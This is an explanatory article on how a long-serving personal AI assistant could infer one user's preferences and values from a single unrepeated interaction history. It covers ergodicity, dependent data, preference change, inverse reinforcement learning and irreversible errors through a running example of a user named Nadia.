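# Learning one person's values from a single lifelong interaction history

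## The problem of learning from one person's unrepeated history

A personal assistant that serves one user for years has to learn what that user wants from a single long record of their interactions. Nobody can rerun that history to see how else it might have gone, the entries in the record depend on one another, and the assistant's own actions helped produce them. Work on the problem draws on statistics, control theory, economics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score.

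Suppose Nadia has used the same assistant for two years. It reads her mail, keeps her calendar and can send messages in her name. In its second week it moved a meeting without asking, and she told it off. Since then it has asked before almost everything, and she has almost always said yes. Last spring she became head of her department. This morning a supplier proposed a new delivery date that fits her calendar, and the assistant can either accept it or ask her first.

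Two years of records are compatible with either choice. Nadia may like having the last word. She may have minded only about that one meeting, which was with her director, and put up with the questions ever since. Or she may have welcomed the questions until her promotion and now find them a nuisance. The assistant cannot go back to its second week, leave the meeting where it was, and see how the next two years turn out.

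The question is practical because commercial assistants now retain memory from month to month. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, refers to hundreds of millions of users and "multi-year time horizons". Inferring people's preferences from such records is still hard. In *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models four to six weeks of people's daily logs, in which about half of the entries were synthetic. The best model correctly answered 55.0% of four-option questions about those people's unstated preferences.

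### Terms

Nadia's two years make up one *history*, or trajectory, which is the time-ordered record of situations, actions and reactions between one user and one assistant. This morning's entry will include the supplier's letter, what the assistant did about it and what Nadia did next. An *episode* is a self-contained run that starts from a reset. A chess program, for example, resets the board after each game, so it can compare ten thousand games that all began the same way.

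Much of statistics assumes that data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each observation is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. If we asked seven hundred randomly chosen strangers whether a certain reminder was welcome, their answers would be close to i.i.d. Nadia's answers on seven hundred successive days would not be, because her answer on Wednesday depends partly on what happened on Tuesday.

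A *reward function* is a numerical score over situations and actions that represents a person's preferences in a model. One for Nadia might give 1 point for each correct reply that goes out, subtract 0.2 for each question the assistant asks her, and subtract 10 for each message it sends that she would have held back. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. If p is the chance that she would have held the message back, sending it is worth 1 − 11p on average and asking first is worth 0.8 − p, so the best policy is to ask whenever p is above 2%. If each question subtracts a full point instead, the threshold rises to 10%.

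*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) goes the other way, from observed behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Here the assistant would watch Nadia handle her own mail and look for scores that make sense of her choices. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) stress in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that behaviour in a single task cannot identify the reward function, because infinitely many fit it. Doubling all of Nadia's scores, for example, would not change her choices. A function that scores everything zero also fits, since it makes no action better than any other. Most IRL methods also need at least one complete trajectory before they can start learning, as Liu and Zhu (2024) point out in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Nadia's will be complete only when she has stopped using the assistant.

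A learner's *prior* and *posterior* are its beliefs, expressed as probabilities, before and after it sees the data. Suppose the assistant starts 30% confident that Nadia wants it to ask before acting. Suppose also that people with this preference object to an unrequested action 80% of the time, and other people object 20% of the time. If Nadia objects, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%.

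*Regret* is the total shortfall of a learner against the best fixed choice known in hindsight. If ℓₜ(x) is the loss from choice x on day t, and xₜ is what the learner actually chose, the regret after T days is

Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ ℓₜ(x),

with both sums running from day 1 to day T. Say that asking every time would have cost Nadia 20 points over a hundred days, that acting every time would have cost her 12, and that the assistant's mixture of the two cost her 15. Its regret is 3. Theorists usually try to show that regret grows more slowly than T, which means that the learner's average daily shortfall shrinks towards zero.

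With a single history, the 12 in that sum is hard to obtain, because Nadia never lived through the hundred days in which the assistant always acted. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that such comparisons seem unknowable, since they require estimating how things would have gone under a different sequence of policies.

### Preferences and values

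The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers X to Y. For an assistant, it helps to define a *preference* more specifically as what a person would choose or rate higher in a given situation at a given moment. For example, at work this month, Nadia would rather have routine replies go out without her.

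*Values* are the more general and lasting concerns that such preferences express and that Nadia would endorse on reflection. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) says that values go beyond specific actions and situations and serve as standards for judging them. Perhaps Nadia lets the assistant write to suppliers but wants to see every message to her sister. These opposite preferences could both come from one value, such as that people close to her should hear from her personally. Her promotion may change what she wants done with the suppliers without changing that value.

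The distinction matters most in situations the record does not cover. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a thin concept, an ordering of two options with no reasons given. Without the reasons, they argue, a system is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse. An assistant that has learned only "suppliers yes, sister no" has little basis for deciding what to do when an old friend writes.

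Amin and colleagues model this by splitting a person's reward into a part that belongs to the task at hand and a part that the person brings to every task. In their example of a working day, fetching coffee, driving and talking to colleagues each have their own goal, while concerns about health, money and moral and legal principles apply to all of them. The split is convenient, but it assumes that the lasting part stays fixed and that one can add it to the rest as a number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the second assumption because people sometimes cannot rank options that differ too much in kind. Most of the mathematics on this subject concerns preferences, and inferring values from them requires assumptions like these.

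### One record instead of many

Machine learning usually uses many records. A company with a million users can pool their data and shuffle them, so that each batch a model learns from is a fair sample of the whole and the effect of one user's bad week averages out. For example, the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, which Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) discuss in *Position*, handles over 400 million requests a day and repeats its cycle of deployment and data collection every hour and a half to two hours. This learning cut the number of suggestions shown by 21% and raised their acceptance rate by 28%. In effect, Cursor Tab learned when not to interrupt, but it learned this about programmers in general. At thirty requests a day, Nadia would produce only about 22,000 in two years.

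The number of separate histories matters as well as the number of data points. Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, distinguish three kinds of data: i.i.d. examples, a single trajectory in which each point may depend on all earlier ones, and m independent trajectories, each of length T. They note that the training data of large language models are of the third kind. For linear regression, *Learning from many trajectories* (2022) shows that once m is large enough relative to the dimension of the problem, the error rate matches that of mT fully independent examples, however long the trajectories are.

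Nadia's assistant has only one trajectory (m = 1). The crudest way to get a guarantee from many trajectories is to count each as one data point, which makes two years of her life a single observation. Anything better requires an assumption about how the process behaves in the long run, such as ergodicity (its average over one long run equals its average over all possible runs). Shekhtman and colleagues mention human dialogue as a process that violates the usual assumptions of this kind.

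Other people's data still help, mainly by supplying the prior. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) first has a proactive assistant learn from a large population of simulated users, then adapts it to its one user on that user's own device. But a response fitted to the population average fails users who differ from it, as *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) points out, and the longer someone has used an assistant, the more they will expect it to know how they differ.

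Behdin and colleagues also formally describe a life without resets, using a description from earlier work on continual learning. The environment is a function that takes the entire history so far and the next action, and returns a probability distribution over what the agent will observe. Each new observation is added to the history, so the agent can never give the environment the same history twice. They contrast this setting with "train-then-fix", the common practice of training a policy in advance and freezing it at release.

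### Four difficulties

Learning a person's values from a single, unrepeated history is hard because observations depend on one another, the person changes, the assistant's actions shape what it sees, and some mistakes cannot be undone.

Dependence makes a record look more informative than it is. Suppose Nadia objects to ten unrequested actions in the week that her father is in hospital. The objections have a common cause, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. With the numbers used above, one objection multiplies by four the odds that she wants to have the last word. If the assistant treated all ten as independent, it would multiply the odds by about a million and go from 30% confidence to near certainty. Dependence also makes proofs harder. Liu and Zhu cannot use earlier analyses that relied on i.i.d. input, because each situation and action in an ongoing trajectory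 affects the next.

The person can also change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks without ever saying so. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, an assistant that replies in the Socratic style has correctly remembered her old preference but missed the change. In the paper's notation, the user has a hidden state uₜ, and the assistant sees only the conversations so far, Hₜ. How good a response is depends on Hₜ only through uₜ. A learner can therefore recall Hₜ perfectly and still score responses by a state the user is no longer in.

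The same researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Of 470 planned events that took place or were under way, 17.5% came with a large shift in preferences, defined as two to five of six related preferences moving at least three points on a seven-point scale. Participants had picked those six because they thought the event might affect them, so the rate for preferences in general is probably lower. People notice when an assistant fails to keep up. One AI companion user interviewed in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) complained, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded."

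Behaviour can also change without a change in preference. Behdin and colleagues distinguish changes in the world around a system from changes in its goals. Nadia's promotion changed the mail she receives and may also have changed what she wants done with it, but the assistant sees only the combined effect on her behaviour.

An assistant's behavior affects the evidence it gets about a person's values. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that people seldom state how they want an assistant to behave. They show it through their reactions, such as correcting the assistant or letting a shortcut pass. An assistant that always asks before acting will therefore collect hundreds of yeses but no evidence about what Nadia would have done had it gone ahead without asking. To account for this, Li, Chen and colleagues built a test environment, MemPABench, in which almost every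 session is live and each assistant's history depends on its own actions and a simulated user's replies. Two assistants that serve the same simulated user can end up with different evidence about her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people also partly construct their preferences during interaction, and that the system therefore helps form the preferences it is trying to learn.

Finally, some errors are permanent, such as sending a message that reveals a colleague's illness. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. They illustrate the problem with an example called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and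 the agent has no way to know which is which. An untried action may lead to Heaven, so the agent has reason to try it, but it may also lead to Hell, which is a *trap*, a situation the agent cannot leave once it has entered. For a personal assistant, the most likely trap may be that the user switches it off after a bad month and so never supplies the data that would have corrected it.

Traps also affect how regret should be defined. If regret is measured against a rival only from the agent's current state, an agent in Hell has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues avoid this by starting the agent and its rival from the same point and letting their paths diverge.

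These difficulties undermine the obvious remedies for one another. More data would make up for the dependence between observations, but if the person's values change, the early data will be out of date by the time there is enough. *Exploration*, which means choosing an action partly for what it will reveal, would fill the gaps that the assistant's own habits have left in the record, but it can also lead the assistant into a trap, a situation from which it cannot recover.

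### A running example

A small model makes some of this easier to calculate with. Each day the assistant chooses a level of initiative x between 0 and 2. At 0 it speaks only when Nadia speaks to it, and at 2 it steps in at every opening. The benefit she gets that day is

y = α + βx + noise,

where α is what the assistant is worth to her when it takes no initiative, β is what each unit of initiative adds, and the noise is the luck of the day. Initiative also interrupts her, and the burden of interruption is x²/2. Doubling the initiative thus quadruples the burden, which seems a fair rough picture of how unwanted messages and needless confirmations wear on people.

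The true values are α = 0 and β = 1. Her average net benefit per day is therefore x − x²/2, which is 0 at x = 0, 1/2 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. The best level is x = 1, and any other level lowers her average net benefit by (x − 1)²/2 a day. The assistant knows the formula for the burden and sees y after each choice, but it has to learn α and β.

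## When one long history is enough

If Nadia's days differed only by chance, the assistant could learn α and β by varying its initiative a little and averaging the results over enough days for the noise to cancel. Whether this averaging works on one person's record depends on ergodicity. The term now covers three separate claims, and people sometimes use evidence against one to attack another.

The first claim is that if Nadia's record runs long enough, the averages in it settle at her own long-run averages. The second is that a pattern across a population also appears within her life from one week to the next. For example, if people who get more reminders miss fewer deadlines, Nadia should miss fewer deadlines in the weeks when she gets more reminders. The third is that an assistant serves the one life Nadia gets by maximising expected reward, which means doing what works best on average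 over many imagined runs of her life.

Nadia's averages might settle at values that nobody else shares. Other people's data would then mislead the assistant about her, but her own record would not.

### Averages over one life

The basic result is the ergodic theorem for Markov chains, which are processes where the probabilities for tomorrow depend only on today's state. Kachaiev, Villa and Rosasco (2026), in *Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory*, state it under an assumption known as uniform geometric ergodicity. Write Xₜ for Nadia's state on day t, and Pᵗ(x, ·) for the probabilities of her possible states t days after she was in state x. The assumption is that there are a distribution π and constants C and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that for every starting state x

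‖Pᵗ(x, ·) − π‖ ≤ Cρᵗ.

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. So wherever Nadia starts, the influence of her starting point dies away at least as fast as ρᵗ. It follows that for any quantity φ with a finite average under π,

(1/T) Σ φ(Xₜ) → the average of φ under π

as T grows, with probability 1. If φ is 1 on days when she welcomes an unrequested action and 0 on other days, the share of such days in her record approaches a fixed number. If she could live her life again, the share would approach the same number.

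This works only if the rule for how her state changes from one day to the next stays the same, and she can get from any state to any other, even if it takes many steps. Kachaiev and colleagues also exclude fixed cycles, though a strict weekly rhythm wouldn't distort long-run averages.

The theorem does not specify how long convergence takes. The *mixing time* measures this as the number of days until the distance to π falls below a chosen ε, starting from the worst possible state. Under the assumption above, it is at most log(C/ε)/log(1/ρ), rounded up, and this bound grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

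Suppose Nadia has two moods. β is 1.5 when she welcomes initiative and 0.5 when she would rather do things herself. Each day she switches mood with probability p. In the long run she spends half her days in each mood, so her average β is 1, as in the original model.

Her moods on two days that lie k days apart have correlation (1 − 2p)ᵏ. Positive correlations make an average over n days less reliable than an average over n independent days. Adding them up, the variance of the average is larger by the factor

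1 + 2 Σ (1 − 2p)ᵏ = (1 − p)/p,

with k running from 1 upwards. Her n days are therefore worth about n·p/(1 − p) independent ones, which is their *effective sample size*. When p is 1/2, every day is a fresh draw and nothing is lost. When p is 0.01, a mood lasts a hundred days on average, and 1,000 days of records are worth about 10. The mixing time is long too. Here C is 1/2 and ρ is 0.98, so it takes 194 days for her starting mood to matter by less than one percentage point.

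Suppose the assistant could read each day's β exactly. After 1,000 days, its estimate of the average would still have a standard error of about 0.16, compared with 0.016 if the days were independent. Nadia would lose only about 0.012 points a day more if the assistant acted on this estimate instead of the true average. She loses about ten times as much, 0.125 points a day, when the assistant acts on the true average instead of adjusting to her mood, because the best level of initiative is 1.5 in one mood and 0.5 in the other, while the average is 1. Long-run averages are hard to learn from a person who changes slowly, and the assistant often doesn't need them.

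Unlike Nadia's moods, which come back, some changes are permanent. Suppose she has a child on day 1,000. Until then she accepted evening messages on 80% of days, and from then on she accepts them on 20%. The average in her record on day 1,000 is 80%, which will never be accurate again, and no further analysis of those thousand days can correct it. If the assistant keeps averaging over the whole record, its estimate on day T is 0.2 + 600/T. This doesn't come within five percentage points of the true rate until day 12,000, thirty years after the birth.

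Strictly, this life does not contradict the ergodic theorem. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove that averages still settle if the process always ends up in the same group of connected states and does not cycle there. The theorem then describes only Nadia's life after the change. It fails when there is a fork, such as an illness from which she may or may not recover. Her long-run average then depends on which branch she takes, so it can't be calculated from a record that ends before the fork, however long that record is.

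### Guarantees for a finite record

Nobody has an infinite record, so a useful guarantee has to bound the error after T days. Kachaiev and colleagues prove one for a learner that sees a single trajectory and has to predict each state from the one before. The best possible prediction, f\*(x), is the mean of tomorrow's state when today's is x. The learner looks for the function with the smallest average squared error along the trajectory, plus a penalty on large coefficients. They define its error ℰ as the squared gap between its predictions and f\*, averaged over π. If f\* is among the functions that the learner can represent, and the weight on the penalty shrinks like 1/√T, then with probability at least 1 − δ

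ℰ ≲ (C/(1 − ρ))² · D · (2 log(6/δ)/√T + 1/T^(3/2)) + ‖w\*‖²/√T.

Here D collects constants that do not depend on T, ‖w\*‖ is the size of the coefficients of f\*, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The bound allows for any starting point, so Nadia's record does not have to start from typical days.

The rate 1/√T matches the best rate for independent data under similar assumptions. In that sense one long history is as good as many separate observations, and dependence only multiplies the error bound by the constant (C/(1 − ρ))². That constant can be large, however, and with Nadia's two moods it is 625. Because the error bound falls only with the square root of T, making up for it would take about 390,000 times as many days. Kachaiev and colleagues suspect that the square comes from their method of proof and that the real penalty is closer to 1/(1 − ρ). That would be 50 here, the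 same order of magnitude as the factor of 99 from the direct calculation.

The constant also grows with the level of detail used to describe the person. In one of Kachaiev and colleagues' examples, a state of d numbers moves by a bounded drift plus random noise. If a is the ratio of the largest drift to the noise, then for large d the quantity 1/(1 − ρ) is about exp(a√d + a²/2). For a = 1 and a state of a hundred numbers, this is about 36,000 steps, or a century if each step is a day. To get a guarantee within Nadia's lifetime, an assistant must therefore describe her with far fewer numbers. But a coarse description may leave out something that affects what she does next, and then her present state is no longer enough for prediction. Kachaiev and colleagues partly deal with this by extending their results to processes where the next state depends on several previous ones.

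Two of their assumptions fit a personal assistant badly. One is that the same transition rule applies every day. A one-way change, such as becoming a parent, satisfies this only if the model includes it from the start as something that might happen on any day. If the person has a 1/1,000 chance each day of becoming a parent, then ρ is 0.999, the constant is a million, and π consists entirely of days after the birth. A learner could then predict badly on every day before the birth and still have zero error by this measure.

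The other assumption is that the system runs by itself. Nadia's assistant changes its own behaviour as it learns, which changes the rule that produces her next day. So the bound suits an assistant that watches her without changing its own behaviour. Inferring a reward function from long-run averages requires an even stronger assumption. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) requires ergodicity under every possible policy.

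### From the population to one person

A company with millions of users would like to avoid this wait by learning from its other users. The psychologist Peter Molenaar set out two conditions under which differences between people reveal how one person varies over time. Everyone must follow the same dynamical laws (homogeneity), and each person's statistical characteristics must stay constant (stationarity). Those characteristics include averages, variances, and how variables move together, both at the same time and with a delay, as Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues (2020) explain in *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*.

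Hardly anything about people meets these conditions. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of smoking. If smoking met the conditions, finding that 20% of a population smoke would mean that everybody smokes for 20% of their life.

When the conditions fail, a relation across people can even have the opposite sign from the relation within each person. Across people, fast typists make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. The same could happen with initiative. Suppose every user, like Nadia, gains 1 point of benefit from each unit of initiative. Users with hard jobs start from α = −1 and set the assistant to x = 1.5, while users with easy jobs start from α = 0.5 and set it to x = 0.5. The first group gets a benefit of 0.5 a day and the second a benefit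 of 1. A regression across users would estimate that each unit of initiative reduces benefit by half a point, even though it raises benefit by 1 point for every user. An assistant that relied on this estimate would take no initiative, and Nadia would lose half a point a day.

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, examined how far real data depart from Molenaar's conditions. They compared variation within people to variation between people in six published datasets of repeated measurements. The samples ranged from 64 to 535 people. In five datasets, participants reported their moods, on schedules from ten times a day for six days to once a day for a hundred days. The sixth contained heart measurements. Fisher and colleagues calculated each person's means, variances and correlations over time. To get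 comparable group statistics, they then grouped the same data into cross-sections, the first containing everyone's first observation, the second everyone's second, and so on.

The means agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups, so a group statistic describes any one member less precisely than it appears to. Correlations also differed. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, gives the example of fear and avoidance, which always went together across people but were unrelated in some individuals. A few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

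Four of the six samples consisted largely of people with psychiatric diagnoses, and none of the measures concerned preferences, so we should not assume that the factor of two to four applies to assistants. But the general finding has held up elsewhere. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, taken while more than 4,000 children and adolescents pressed buttons and occasionally had to cancel a press. Those who cancelled faster tended to have more activity in frontal and parietal regions, but within one person, activity there tended to be higher on the trials where cancelling was slower. Mistry and colleagues had to infer the cancelling time on each trial from a model, but the link between brain activity and ordinary reaction times,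 which need no model, also reversed sign in several brain areas.

Even the categories psychologists use may not carry over to an individual. Lundh describes a study by Molenaar and Campbell that looked for the Big Five personality factors in long records of individual people. Some people's answers varied along two dimensions, others' along three or four, and the questions grouped differently from person to person.

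Population data seem to give an assistant a fair first guess at the level of something, such as how many reminders a new user will tolerate, but a much poorer guess at what raises or lowers that level for that user. The assistant mostly needs to know what raises or lowers it, because it has to decide what to change. In the model, this is β, which the regression across users estimated incorrectly. More encouragingly, Zuidersma and colleagues note that a single subject can be enough, because the statistical power of a study of one person comes from the number of repeated observations. Given the two moods discussed earlier, that number should be the number of effective observations.

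Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, examined how much of the variation in what people express is stable. For each of 1,667 Reddit users, they took three posts from different forums. They had a language model fill in psychological questionnaires as if it had written each post, using features that two methods had extracted from the text. The questionnaires covered 26 scales, ten of them for Schwartz's types of values. Between 72% and 74% of the variance was within persons and the rest was between them, and values were no more stable than the other traits measured.

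This figure needs care, because Harry and colleagues calculated the stable share as

Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)).

The study therefore counts everything that isn't stable as within-person variation, including measurement error. The researchers argue that noise doesn't explain the result, partly because all 26 scales gave nearly the same result with both extraction methods. But when the two methods scored the same posts on the same scale, their scores had an average correlation of only 0.06. Scores that agree so little must contain a good deal of error. The similar results for personality, values and attitudes to risk might also mean that the scores mostly reflect something common to all the scales, such as the tone of a post. The study gives good reason not to infer someone's values from a single message, but it is weak evidence that the values themselves change.

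A record can be informative even when the person varies a lot from post to post. If 27% of the variance in one post is stable, the stable share would be about 92% in averages over thirty posts from unrelated contexts. Long-run averages can be stable even for a very changeable person, as long as the changes go back and forth.

### Expected reward and the run that is lived

Even if the assistant knows all the probabilities, it may serve Nadia badly by maximising expected reward, because an expectation is an average over many runs and she has only one.

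Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. A player starts with 100 and in every round stakes a fraction f of the current total. Heads adds 50% of the stake, and tails takes away 40% of it. The expected total after T rounds is 100(1 + 0.05f)ᵀ, so a player who maximises it stakes everything in every round. After two rounds the four equally likely totals are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three players in four have lost money. Over many rounds a player gets about as many heads as tails, and each such pair multiplies the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After a hundred rounds the typical total is about 0.50, but a very small group of extremely lucky players raises the expected total to about 13,000.

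The growth of a single run depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor. This average is highest at f = 1/4, where the typical player gains about 0.6% a round. Reinforcement learning does not find this value by itself. When researchers trained PPO, a widely used algorithm, on the game, its policies also ended with less than they started with. Baumann and colleagues note that optimising the average reward per step over an infinite horizon does not help either, because that method still takes an expectation first.

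Trust could plausibly behave like the player's money. Suppose each bold action is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and a user delegates 50% more work after a good outcome and 40% less after a bad one. After twenty such actions, the average amount of delegated work across all users would be 2.65 times the starting amount. But the typical user would be delegating about a third as much as at the start, and three users in four would be delegating less. A company that tracked only the average would think this was a great success. If the gains and losses were a quarter as large, the average would rise by only 28%, but the typical user would also be delegating 13% more.

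Their other example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes ten steps through a crowd, with a 1% risk that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes twenty steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always goes through the crowd makes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points in its life. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning. Destruction is a trap in the sense of the previous section, and the per-trip average leaves out the future deliveries it prevents.

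Expected reward can still be the right goal. Baumann and colleagues prove that the two averages agree in the long run when rewards depend only on the current move between states and the process always ends up in the same connected group of states. The model of Nadia's initiative meets these conditions, because each day's benefit depends only on that day's x and luck. The averages can differ when rewards build on earlier rewards, when the rules change, or when some states have no way out. Baumann and colleagues review three remedies, one of which learns a transformation of the returns (in the coin game, a logarithm would work). All three succeed in the coin game, but researchers have so far tried them only in fairly simple environments.

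### Are human lives too non-ergodic to model?

Some critics think all this rules out modelling people in general. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Their main premise would apply equally to Nadia's assistant. A model that makes small errors on past data can be expected to make small errors on future data only if both come from the same distribution. Human beings and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems, so in their view this condition never holds and nobody can sample human behaviour adequately.

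The premise is partly right. However much data the assistant has from before the child, it cannot predict how Nadia will feel about evening messages afterwards, and the guarantees of Kachaiev and colleagues do not apply to someone whose transition rule itself changes. But being non-ergodic does not make a process impossible to model. The coin game is non-ergodic, yet anyone can model it completely, because the two possible growth factors stay the same from toss to toss even though the player's total never settles. Landgrebe and Smith discuss this game and reply that it does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack recurrent patterns. So the argument depends on whether people show recurrent patterns, which is an empirical question.

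The evidence is mixed. Heino and colleagues regard people as complex systems and think that exact prediction is impossible beyond some short horizon. They tested 20 people's records of nine motivation variables and found that many or most of the series had shifting trends and levels, and that longer series failed more of the tests. Yet they also report that models fitted to individual smokers have predicted those smokers' behaviour with "stunning accuracy". When they analysed one participant's motivation in detail, the same few profiles kept returning, but mostly in the second half of the record, so an observer who stopped halfway would have missed many of them.

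The two-mood model suggests how both findings can be true. The table shows how the rate of switching affects 1,000 days of data and forecasts made from today's mood.

| Daily chance of switching | Effective observations in 1,000 days | Chance of the same mood tomorrow | Chance of the same mood in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 111 | 90% | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 99% | 77% |
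| 0.1% | under 2 | 99.9% | 97% |

The more slowly a person changes, the less we can learn from her record about the long run, but the better we can predict what she will want tomorrow. If she changes once in three years, the ergodic theorem is of almost no use. But an assistant that expects her to want next week what she wanted this week will nearly always be right. It needs only local stability, meaning that what she wants stays roughly the same between the latest evidence and the assistant's next action. An assistant that keeps learning can keep this gap short. Landgrebe and Smith allow that partial models of complex systems work, and most of what Nadia asks for, such as deciding whether to accept a delivery date, needs only a partial model.

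Local stability can break without warning. Heino and colleagues describe a hundred days of data in which two variables have a strong positive correlation for the first fifty days and a strong negative one for the next fifty. The average correlation over the whole record is zero, which describes none of the days. A learner that used only the last ten days would be wrong or undecided for up to ten days after the reversal and right otherwise. Tracking methods choose how much of the past to use, but no choice helps with a situation that has never occurred before, or with predicting what Nadia will want in ten years.

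For these reasons, what an assistant can learn from a record depends on how often the relevant situation has occurred, and the number of entries is a poor measure of that. Nadia deals with suppliers every day, so a few months of history may be enough. Her department draws up its budget once a year, so after two years the assistant has seen her do it only twice, however many messages each budget produced. The situations that would reveal most about her values, such as a parent's illness or a choice between two careers, may occur only a few times in her life.

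## Inferring preferences from a history that is still unfolding

Nadia writes to her sister every week, and she always does it herself. After two years the assistant has about a hundred examples, more than it has for most things that matter to her. It still cannot tell from them why she does it, and it needs to know the reason to decide what to do when circumstances change.

### Why choices do not fix a reward function

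Two possible reward functions for these messages both subtract 0.3 points when Nadia spends her own time writing. One adds 1 point if her sister hears from her personally, and the other adds 2 points if the message contains no mistakes. Nadia makes no mistakes about her own family, while the assistant currently makes mistakes in half of such messages.

| Reward function | Nadia writes | Assistant writes, 50% wrong | Assistant writes, 5% wrong |
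|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

At present both functions score writing the message herself exactly 0.7 points higher than handing it over. Most IRL methods assume that people sometimes pick the worse option, and do so less often when the difference in score is larger. Since the difference is the same here, both functions predict the same rate of lapses, and another hundred weeks of messages would fit both equally well. Then the company releases a better model that gets only 5% wrong. Nadia will now hand the job over if she cares about accuracy, but not if she cares about personal contact. In the second case, an assistant that had concluded she cares about accuracy might start writing to her sister in her name.

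*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023) makes the same general point and describes a common remedy, the principle of maximum entropy. Among the policies that match a person's behaviour on average, the learner picks the most random one. This gives a single policy, but both of Nadia's reward functions lead to it, so the learner still can't choose between them.

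A change of environment would settle it. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses from several environments in which to watch an expert, each time picking the one that scores best on a measure of information, given those it has already picked. An assistant cannot move Nadia into another environment to see what she does there, so it has to wait for changes to happen. Upgrades to its own abilities are changes of the right kind, and they are fairly frequent. Repeated IRL also depends on new tasks.

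A settled routine makes the problem worse. In *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data*, Self, Mahmud and colleagues (2020) study systems that steer towards a target. They note that once such a system reaches the target, new observations contain almost no information, so the estimate of the reward may never converge. If Nadia's inbox is empty every evening, for example, the assistant cannot tell how much effort she would put into clearing a backlog.

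They propose first learning the rule that maps situations to actions, then using it to generate answers for situations that have not occurred. The learner treats these artificial answers as extra data. This makes better use of a varied early record, but the answers are only as good as the rule. In the sister's case, the assistant would have learned the rule while it was getting half the messages wrong, so the artificial answers would also fit both reward functions.

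### Updating after every action

Liu and Zhu developed a method, MERIT-IRL, that revises its estimate after each action instead of waiting for a complete trajectory. Let θ be the list of numbers that defines a reward function, such as the points for accuracy and for personal contact. Let π_θ(a | s) be the probability that a person with that reward function takes action a in situation s. The loss at step t is

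Lₜ(θ) = −γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + (λγᵗ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first term penalises a θ that gave Nadia's actual choice a low probability. Leaving γᵗ aside, it is 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. The second term pulls θ towards a prior guess θ̄, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The discount factor γ is below 1, so both terms shrink as t grows. To compute π_θ from θ, the method assumes the person maximises the discounted sum of future rewards plus a bonus for randomness, which makes better actions exponentially more likely.

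After each new action, the method improves its policy by one step. It estimates how much reward each possible action would bring under the current θ and makes actions with higher estimates more probable. It then uses this policy to generate two complete lives. It simulates the first entirely, starting from Nadia's first recorded situation. For the second, it keeps her real record up to the present and simulates only the rest.

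Finally, the method compares the two lives and updates θ with a single gradient step. Suppose the reward is linear, a weighted sum of features such as accuracy and personal contact. If the life with her real record contains more personal contact than the imaginary one, the weight on personal contact goes up. The same step also pulls θ towards θ̄. Solving the whole problem from scratch would fit the record better, but her next action might arrive before the calculation finished.

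The imagined completion matters because without it, the method would treat the present as the end of the history. It would compare only the record so far with an imaginary life of the same length. Suppose Nadia spends a morning setting up a filing system. If her history ended at noon, the best explanation would be that she likes filing. With the completion, the time she will save later can also explain why she did it.

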